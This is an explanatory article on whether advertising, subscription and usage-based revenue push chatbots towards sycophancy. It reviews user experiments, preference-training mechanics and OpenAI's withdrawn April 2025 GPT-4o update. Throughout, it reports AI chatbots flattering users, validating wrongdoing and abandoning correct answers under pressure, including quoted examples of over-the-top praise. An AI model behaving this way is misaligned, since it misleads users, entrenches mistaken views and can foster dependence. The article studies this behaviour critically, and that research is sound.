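# How subscription, advertising and usage-based revenue affect chatbot sycophancy

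## What is chatbot sycophancy, and how do chatbots earn money?

Chatbot sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies to whatever a person types. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a catalogue by three former US consumer-protection officials, lists reports of financial and medical harm, emotional dependence and delusional thinking, but does not estimate how common such cases are.

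Companies decide how their chatbots behave, and they need revenue. Some sell advertising, some sell subscriptions, some charge by usage, and the largest do several of these at once. It is harder to determine whether any of these revenue sources rewards flattery than whether chatbots flatter. Hardly anyone has directly compared sycophancy across revenue models, so much of the argument relies on companies' incentives and on evidence from older media.

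### Agreement, praise and validation

A chatbot can be sycophantic about facts. For example, it explains that antibiotics do not work on viruses, but when the user insists that they cure flu, it apologises and agrees. Sycophancy can also take the form of praise, as when a user asks whether to send a first short story full of clichés to a magazine and the chatbot says it is ready for print. It can also validate conduct, as when a user admits to reading a partner's messages in secret and the chatbot replies that anyone would have done the same.

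*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy slightly differently, by whether the chatbot goes along with a claim of fact (informational), a judgement (cognitive) or a feeling (affective). The short story and the secret reading would both count as cognitive. Affective sycophancy would include a chatbot affirming a user's fury at a colleague without knowing what the colleague did.

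A sycophantic answer can be true, since the short story might happen to be good. Du and colleagues use this point to distinguish sycophancy from hallucination, in which a model produces statements with no basis in reality or in its data. A sycophantic answer leans towards the user, which one can test by changing what the user appears to want. If the chatbot calls a story strong when the user claims to have written it, and weak when the user attributes it to a rival, the difference between the two verdicts is sycophancy, whatever the story's merits.

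Warmth is a matter of tone, so a chatbot can disagree warmly, for example by telling the writer kindly that the story needs another draft. Dependence is a user's reliance on a chatbot when that reliance is hard to reduce or displaces other help, judgement or relationships. Flattery may increase dependence, but so may usefulness. A programmer can come to rely on a blunt, accurate chatbot until working without it feels impossible, and many people enjoy a compliment without becoming dependent.

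Sponsored steering means slanting an answer towards a product to benefit its advertiser. It can even discourage flattery, since a chatbot promoting running shoes might criticise the pair the user already owns. Because steering and sycophancy are separate problems, a company that sells advertising could keep its chatbot's answers entirely free of sponsors' influence and still have a chatbot that flatters users.

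### How a model learns to flatter without anyone wanting it

People usually flatter to gain something, but Du and colleagues trace a language model's flattery to its training data, training objectives and design choices. The most important objective here is preference training, which trains a model to give answers that people, or a model of people's ratings, score highly. The company shows raters two answers to the same question and asks which is better. It then uses their choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores every answer, and adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. In the usual formula, if the two answers have scores a and b, the chance that a rater picks the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Suppose two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 60% of the time. The formula then gives agreement a bonus of about 0.4 points,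 so training favours agreement whenever it lowers the score for other qualities that raters notice, including accuracy, by less than that.

Raters do seem to favour agreement. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and raised their evaluations, even when they recognised that it was insincere or inaccurate. The process doesn't require a commercial motive. A university that trained a model on the same ratings should expect them to reward agreement just as much, even if it had no plan to sell the model.

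Flattery in a chatbot that carries advertising does not show that the advertising caused it. Revenue could still influence flattery indirectly, by affecting which ratings a company collects, how hard it works to reduce flattery, and whether it withdraws an overly flattering version that users like, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

### Three ways of charging

Advertising usually pays for a free tier. OpenAI introduced ads to ChatGPT in February 2026 and matches them to the current conversation. Advertisers can pay per click. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that per-click bidding and bidding optimized for outcomes, such as a sale, together made up most campaigns by the end of August. Ad revenue therefore depends on people coming back, talking about something an advertiser sells, and responding to the ad, so an hour-long conversation about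 a bereavement may earn nothing.

A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages as for thousands, up to some limit. The company's revenue from each subscriber therefore depends on retention, the share of users who stay from one period to the next, or equivalently on churn, the share who leave. On a plan that costs $8 a month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $160 if 5% of subscribers leave each month, but stays for ten months and pays $80 if 10% leave.

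Usage-based pricing charges customers for how much they use. The usual unit is the token, a small piece of text (often a word or part of one) that models read and write. Developers pay per token when their programs call a model through an API, an interface that lets programs communicate. Some consumer apps charge per message or sell credits that users spend.

All three models have some link to engagement, which means how much and how often people use a product, measured in messages, minutes or daily users. But more engagement doesn't always bring in more revenue, and with chatbots it also raises costs. Every answer has an inference cost, which is what the company spends on the computing that produces it. A subscriber who chats all night pays no more than one who asks a question a week, but costs much more to serve. Under token pricing, longer conversations bring in more money, and they are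 profitable as long as the price exceeds the cost. With advertising, the ads have to earn more than the answers around them cost to produce. Social networks hardly face this problem because showing one more post costs them very little, which is one reason to be careful when comparing them with chatbots.

These revenue models overlap. ChatGPT Go subscribers pay a monthly fee and also see ads. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists the plan at $8 a month in the United States. Ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), so a user who upgrades from Go to the more expensive Plus plan stops seeing them. Companies also sell chatbots to businesses, under contracts that may charge by the seat, by usage or by both. In that case the employees who use the chatbot and enjoy its flattery don't decide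 whether to renew the contract, because their employer pays for it.

### Who earns what

Most reported revenue figures are run rates, also called annualized revenue, which a company calculates by scaling its sales over a recent period up to a full year. They measure how fast money is coming in, and can differ greatly from what the company will earn.

OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue reached about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter. But annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately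 Needs Growth* (2026). That figure is higher than the $40 billion that four quarters like the third would bring in. OpenAI calculates it by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

OpenAI describes its business as having four parts: advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and usage-based APIs. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that business customers supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, and attributes the growth to coding tools and products for work. Consumer subscriptions probably make up most of the rest, because advertising is still small.

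Advertising revenue is growing quickly, though. Its annualized run rate passed $1 billion by the end of August, and in early December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put it at $3 billion. That figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November when brands spend heavily to reach buyers, and may prove to be only a holiday peak. Friar put the rate before the holiday period at $2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is the safer number until January figures appear, and it equals about 4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

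The $2 billion comes to less than $2 a year for each of the more than 1 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. The figure per person who sees ads is somewhat higher, because many users pay for ad-free plans or live where OpenAI sells no ads. A Go subscriber at the American price pays $96 a year. For now, then, a free user is worth far more to OpenAI as a possible subscriber than as someone who sees ads. That could change as more advertisers arrive. Their number rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

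The company's priorities may be shifting too. OpenAI, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, wants employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). A company that needs revenue soon has more reason to show free users ads, or persuade them to pay, than one that puts growth first and can afford to serve users who bring in little.

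Anthropic, which makes Claude, earns more than OpenAI from far fewer people. It told investors that its third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026), and its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The research firm Emarketer expects only 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini (MediaPost, *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*).

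Enterprises account for roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an estimate in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The analyst interviewed there expects usage-based charging to replace subscriptions eventually. Anthropic treats the two separately when calculating its run rate. According to a Reuters Breakingviews columnist quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it adds 13 times the last 28 days of usage-based sales to 12 times a month's subscription revenue. Large accounts contribute much of Anthropic's revenue. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000, while enterprise users who do not write code average less than $75 a month, citing the company's filing for its stock-market listing.

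The two companies' totals are not exactly comparable because they count some sales differently. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that a $70 billion figure for OpenAI that circulated in September was an attempt to restate its revenue using Anthropic's method. On that basis, the gap between the companies is much narrower than the gap between $81 billion and $50 billion.

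Revenue totals are less helpful for the other large companies, because the chatbot is one product inside a much bigger business. Google offers Gemini free, sells subscriptions to fuller versions and charges developers by the token, but its parent company still earns most of its revenue from advertising in other products. Meta also earns most of its revenue from advertising, and its assistant is free inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A chatbot in that position can pay for itself without showing ads if it keeps people in an app that does show them. Elon Musk's xAI sells subscriptions to its chatbot Grok and charges developers by use.

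Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots that companies sell mainly as a friend, partner or character. They typically let people chat for free and charge for a subscription or extras. These companies are small next to OpenAI, but they sell the relationship itself, so if payment and dependence go together anywhere, they would probably do so in these apps.

None of these figures measures sycophancy. A company could measure how flattery affects its revenue with an A/B test, in which it gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. In August 2025, Georgetown Law listed as open questions whether companies had run such tests on sycophantic behaviour and what they had found about retention and conversion to paid accounts. Flattery and user dependence may well affect revenue from ad clicks, monthly fees and tokens differently.

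## Do users reward flattery with trust, use or money?

A company gains from flattery only if users respond by coming back more often, keeping a subscription or sending more work. Researchers have mostly measured instead whether people rate a flattering chatbot highly, trust it and say they would use it again. Some have let people choose between chatbots, but none of the experiments below asked anyone to pay for one.

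*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expect of AI. Asking people what they want in general doesn't settle whether they reward flattery, because the same people may still enjoy hearing that they are right.

### Hearing that you were in the right

The evidence that users reward flattery comes largely from experiments about personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance, on a total of 1,604 people. About half read one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and imagined being the writer, whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either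 took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. The other half described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse.

Approval made people more convinced that they were right. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot sided with them rated their own behaviour about two points more right than other participants did in the imagined disputes (62% higher), and one point more right in the real ones (25% higher). They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. They rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13%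 higher.

The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science*, under the same title, adds 801 people who read the same imagined disputes. The researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from a person trusted the writer more and were more likely to want advice from the same source again, but the reply swayed both groups' views of the dispute equally. The researchers also examined what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those the AI had disapproved of, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had backed.

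Despite the paper's title, neither version measures dependence in the sense of reliance that users find hard to reduce. The closest measure is the question about using the chatbot again, which people answered minutes after a single exchange and at no cost.

### Compared with what?

The 13% gap is between a chatbot that approves of what you did and one that condemns it, so some of it may reflect a dislike of being scolded. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies for approval.

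The flattering chatbot in the live experiment endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial products do, so the researchers in effect compared something like an ordinary chatbot with an unusually stern one. In a separate test of 11 models, they found that AI endorsed users' conduct 49% more often than human advisers did, and sided with the user in 51% of disputes where the Reddit forum had ruled against the user.

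*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one and a challenging one that questioned the user's reasoning. Language models tend to agree with users by default, so a second step removed validating phrases from each neutral reply. In one of the experiments, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots about a personal problem, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The flattering chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

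So flattery still appeals to many people in a fairer comparison, at least for personal problems, but 45% of these people preferred a chatbot that did not flatter them.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest trial of the group, in which 1,364 people spent three weeks either holding 12 conversations with one of the three chatbots or having no chatbot. Those with the flattering version felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and this feeling grew over time, but their mood after each session did not improve in the same way. By the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, while the neutral group's preference for people was 0.37 points larger on a seven-point scale. Users of the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), although they spent as much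 time with other people as before. This looks like a small step towards dependence, and it is the best experimental sign here that flattery could build a habit.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for politics, from three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, and they regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Talking to an agreeable chatbot left them with more extreme and more confident opinions.

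*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the third experiment, in which some chatbots supplied facts about the topic while others only validated or disagreed. Validation accounted for people's enjoyment, and the one-sided facts accounted for the shift in their opinions. A company that removed the compliments but kept the selective facts might therefore make its chatbot less enjoyable while still distorting users' views. A chatbot could also be pleasant and still give both sides of the evidence.

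### When there is a decision to make

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reach much less gloomy conclusions in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They used 30 decision tasks from earlier economic research, such as choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger, splitting money between savings and a stock fund, and working out a household's tax bill. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten tasks. For each task, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to one of two chatbots for about three minutes. One chatbot had instructions meant to make it resemble ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions plus a request to help participants feel confident in their initial leaning.

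The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. The figure for the more sycophantic version was 77%.

If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, it should widen the gap between people who lean in opposite directions. The researchers measured the gap between the average choices of those who leaned high and those who leaned low, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely choices on that task vary. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03. Talking to the ordinary chatbot lowered the high-leaning group's average by 0.113 and raised the low-leaning group's by 0.103, so the gap shrank by 0.216, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, it shrank by only 0.033, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

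Extra flattery thus cancelled most of the moderating effect of advice, but it didn't widen the gap between people. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected even the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

Their explanation is that chatbots convey useful information and users allow for the slant. Suppose the best arguments favour giving $1, and the chatbot shifts its advice by 30 cents towards whatever the user already favours. A user who expects this corrects for the 30 cents and arrives at $1, whether they were leaning higher or lower. If the chatbot shifts its advice by 60 cents, the same user corrects for only half of it and ends up 30 cents away from $1. People who used AI at least weekly did converge more than the rest, which is what one would expect if experience teaches users how much to discount. People also made smaller errors on tasks with a right answer after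 talking to the ordinary chatbot. However, the evidence for this mechanism is mostly correlational, and Conlon and Schwardmann treat it as suggestive.

Their evidence on demand is more relevant to revenue. After each conversation, participants rated its usefulness and enjoyableness on a five-point scale, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. Overall, participants chose the same chatbot about 65% of the time.

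These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of extra flattery on choosing the chatbot again runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 0.1, which rules out much of a preference for it. On these tasks, a company would have gained more from a better model than from a more flattering one. Replacing the older GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised usefulness by 0.18 points, enjoyment by 0.12 and the share choosing the same chatbot by 5.3 percentage points.

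### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team compared, so their findings can both be true. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot of roughly ordinary agreeableness to a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more agreeable one.

How users respond to flattery probably also depends on the subject of the conversation. Someone calculating a tax bill for a bonus wants the right number, while someone who has fallen out with a sister has a self-image to protect and may have no answer to check the advice against. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked people which tasks they would like AI help with, people wanted it more for complicated tasks and those with a correct answer, and less for moral ones. These participants seem to have wanted a competent adviser, but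 they might have wanted something else from a conversation about their marriage. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that flattery may have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity.

The teams also measured demand differently. In the experiments on quarrels, people stated how likely they were to return, and their answers had no consequences. Conlon and Schwardmann told participants that for a randomly chosen 1% of them, one answer would decide which chatbot they got later. Economists call this an incentivised choice because it gives people a reason to answer truthfully. The incentive was weak, however, because each participant had only a 1% chance of affecting a conversation of a few minutes.

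### Some flattery, but not ever more

Together, the experiments suggest that people like a chatbot more as it moves from disagreement towards ordinary agreeableness, and that their liking then levels off. Testing this properly requires several levels of flattery in one experiment. Naveed and Fain came closest by giving GPT-5.4-mini four personas: an objective one that put accuracy before agreement, the model's ordinary behaviour, a softly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one.

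When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up with the right one 82% of the time, the ordinary persona 60%, the soft flatterer 45% and the strong flatterer 9%. The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. People rated the objective persona lowest for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 on a five-point scale, against 4.41 for the ordinary persona. Neither flatterer scored significantly higher than the ordinary persona for respect, satisfaction or trust.

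That pattern would be expected if people want some flattery but not ever more of it. It is not strong evidence that they don't want more, because with about 50 people per persona the experiment could easily have missed a small preference for stronger flattery. The objective persona may also have scored lower because of its tone. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so a chatbot that disagreed more warmly might have scored as well as the others. In that case users would be rewarding courtesy, which does not make answers less accurate.

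Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in models' sycophancy since 2024, though competition should have increased it if users always rewarded more flattery. They sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. All of them were less sycophantic than the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot, and nearly three-quarters were less sycophantic than its ordinary one. The earliest models in the sample were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the estimated change since 2024 is a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, well within the range of chance.

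Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. The flat trend could also mean that demand still favours more flattery but companies are training against it in response to public criticism. The test covers only first replies to short questions about economic decisions. Apart from one set taken from ChatGPT itself, the replies were collected through the models' APIs with the researchers' own instructions, whereas consumer products add different instructions and may remember a user's earlier conversations. The test also would not detect a chatbot becoming more indulgent about people's private lives while staying even-handed about stock funds.

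An average can also hide that some users want more flattery and others want less. None of these experiments offered lonely or distressed users more flattery than ordinary chatbots supply and gave them a choice with consequences. A levelling-off is least certain for these users.

### Users who notice

Flattery should lose some of its value to a company once users see through it, but in the experiments they often did not. Cheng and colleagues found that people called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) treats this inability to tell the difference as one more reason to worry, and blames companies' commercial decisions for the flattery. The experiments show that a company might profit from flattery, but they can't establish that it chose to do so.

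People who use chatbots every day are sometimes more alert to sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum on ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Some users had devised their own tests, in which they asked a rival chatbot the same question, reworded it to see whether the answer flipped, or pretended to be a different person. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up gave it deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported those too.

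Many users then wrote standing instructions telling the chatbot to challenge them, a subject that came up in about 8% of the discussions. Others learned to skip the compliments. Some moved to a competitor such as Grok, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI altogether. A company that relies on subscriptions risks losing those last two groups as paying customers.

Other users valued and defended the validation. Some who were dealing with trauma or isolation said it had helped them through a crisis. Noshin and colleagues also saw complaints when ChatGPT became colder. They estimate that users expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the discussions and negative feelings in 9.5%, and that users mentioned a loss of trust in 1.3% and a worry about addiction in 1.4%.

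These percentages are weak evidence about users in general. The researchers searched for posts with words related to sycophancy, so they sampled only people already discussing it, and they counted emotional words by computer. The posts also don't show how many of those who threatened to leave actually did. They do show that flattery repels some customers and attracts others, so its net effect on revenue depends on which group is larger and which of them pays.

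### From liking to paying

There is even less evidence about how much people use a flattering chatbot than about how much they like it. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between personas in the number of messages exchanged. In policy discussions, people averaged 3.6 exchanges per topic with the objective chatbot and 3.3 with the strong flatterer. The number of exchanges also did not differ in a second study, in which 198 people sought feedback on emails they had written. However, the policy discussions were limited to seven exchanges and the participants were doing a paid task, so flattery might still lengthen conversations in other settings.

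Dropout in the three-week trial is a rough measure of retention. About 16% of those with a chatbot failed to finish, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between the flattering, neutral and challenging versions. But they paid participants for taking part and gave a bonus for completing all the sessions, whereas a subscriber has to decide whether the chatbot is worth another month's fee.

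None of these studies measured months of ordinary use, renewals or payments. A change too small for most academic experiments to detect can still be worth a lot of money. On the $8 plan from the previous section, if a less flattering chatbot raised monthly churn from 5% to 6.5%, the average subscription would shorten from 20 months to about 15, and revenue per subscriber would fall from $160 to $123. If flattery instead drove people away, the company would lose money by keeping it. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a rise in churn from 5% to 6.5% within a month, a trial would need roughly 3,800 subscribers in each group, or about five times as many people in all as Conlon and Schwardmann recruited.

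A large chatbot company could easily assemble those groups, and it already has the renewal records and routinely runs A/B tests. OpenAI A/B tested the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, and reported that the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

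## How does a revenue target reach a chatbot's behaviour?

Pursuing revenue can lead a company to release a flattering chatbot, even if nobody there asks for flattery. Managers turn the revenue goal into a measure they can track within days or weeks, such as the share of users who come back the next day. Engineers build several versions of the model, and the company releases the one that scores best on that measure. If more users come back to a version that praises them, the company releases that version.

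OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because tests with users had gone well, even though it had already listed sycophancy among the behaviours its models should avoid. This is the best-documented case, and it doesn't support many users' suspicion that sycophancy is deliberate. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, many people called it a business decision meant to keep them using ChatGPT, and one likened it to the features of social networks.

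### From revenue to return visits

Revenue is a poor guide to whether last week's update was good, because subscribers renew monthly and a price change or a rival's launch can affect sales more than a new model does. Companies therefore watch usage instead. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. The decision was controversial in a company that had judged its work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

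Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, was asked in a podcast interview, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), to divide 100 points among his metrics. He gave them all to long-term retention, meaning whether people are still coming back after three months, and said that revenue follows from it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) similarly says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get what they came for. It adds that the company also tracks whether people return, and that those who find ChatGPT helpful will decide to subscribe.

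Much of what raises retention is unrelated to flattery. Turley credits web search and personalisation, and attributes about a third of ChatGPT's growth to removing obstacles such as the need to log in. But retention also includes people who keep returning because they can't stop. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have been a result of their troubles rather than the cause, but either way, frequent visits don't show that a chatbot is helping its users.

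Return rates are also slow to collect. To measure retention after 30 days, a company has to keep each group of users on the same chatbot for 30 days, as Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They worked with Chai Research, which runs a companion app, and trained a reward model to predict faster signals, such as whether the user sent another message. The chatbot then drafted several replies at each turn, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

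Choosing replies for engagement can therefore benefit a chatbot company, at least with a weak model from 2021 that had plenty of room to improve. Chai did not measure sycophancy, though, and better storytelling could have produced the same numbers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changed several things at once in this update, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data was. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) singles out a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. In training, OpenAI combines several such signals into one score. The company believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

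A modest change in how training signals are weighted can reverse what a model learns. Suppose that agreeing with the user lowers an answer's score by one point on the main signal and raises it by two points on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, agreement lowers the combined score by 0.4 and training discourages it. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, agreement raises the combined score by 0.2 and training encourages it. These numbers are invented, but engineers who add users' feedback for good reasons could unintentionally train a model to flatter in this way.

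The engineers produced many versions of the update, and OpenAI gave samples of users the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Before release, HH also went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said they found that HH felt off, because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

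OpenAI gives a milder account. It says some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. If so, the company deserves less blame, since overruling a specific warning is worse than overruling a vague unease. In both accounts, OpenAI gave favourable numbers from users more weight than the impressions of a few experts. Its release process included no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

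The update reached all users by Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

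The rollback did not remove the sycophancy entirely. It restored GG, a version from late March, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. A company chooses between whole models, so it may accept some sycophancy to keep improvements in areas such as coding.

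The HH update did well in testing but badly in public. The people who complained may have been unusually vocal, while the average user was content. Another possible reason is that an A/B test can miss harm to a company's reputation. When screenshots of absurd praise spread online, they put off users in both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the damage. The episode shows that flattery can embarrass a company, but not that it drives away more users than it attracts, and OpenAI has not published retention figures for the days when everyone had HH.

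OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Looking at satisfaction over a longer period should help if people tire of flattery or discover that it misled them. It would help much less with users who become dependent, because they will still be using the chatbot three months later.

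### "Code red"

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

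At the start of December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on a prominent ranking, Altman went further by declaring a "code red" and telling employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), which Mint reprinted as *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. According to the report, these signals include one-click user feedback, and an internal shift towards relying on them had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

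People who had worked on GPT-4o told the *Journal* that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. OpenAI then trained the model on a distillation of their choices, a method staff called local user preference optimization, or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily in this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same question. Engineers therefore kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

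The claim that training on user signals greatly increased engagement comes from the same report. According to the article, the gain appeared on internal dashboards of daily active users, and one person who worked on the model called it "like a 'wow' bump". Schechner and colleagues do not name the person or give a figure, and reprints and reposts of the article add no evidence. The remark is about GPT-4o, so it does not show that the December push raised engagement.

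Still, the claim is plausible and fits what employees separately told the *Times* about HH. It's less clear how much of the gain came from flattery, since answers can be clearer, quicker to read or better suited to everyday requests without improving a model's science score. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it balances users' feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted training to keep feedback from having too much influence.

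### Growth, investors or revenue?

ChatGPT carried no advertising in April or December 2025, and Altman's memo delayed plans to introduce it (Fortune, 2025). A company can therefore come under pressure to please users, and release a sycophantic model as a result, without selling ads. Plans for future advertising might still have played a part, because advertisers pay more for a larger audience. This is more plausible for December than for April, because Turley said in the BG2Pod interview that ads had come up several times over the years but that OpenAI began working out its principles for them only at the end of 2025.

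Subscriptions were already bringing in money, so they are an obvious possible explanation, but the metric in the HH case fits them only loosely. A daily return rate counts a free user's visit the same as a subscriber's, and in April 2025 a free user who came back every day used OpenAI's computing power and paid nothing. A company that wanted only the next month's subscription revenue would have looked more closely at who upgraded and who cancelled. OpenAI may also have done that, but it has not published the full list of measures it used to compare the versions.

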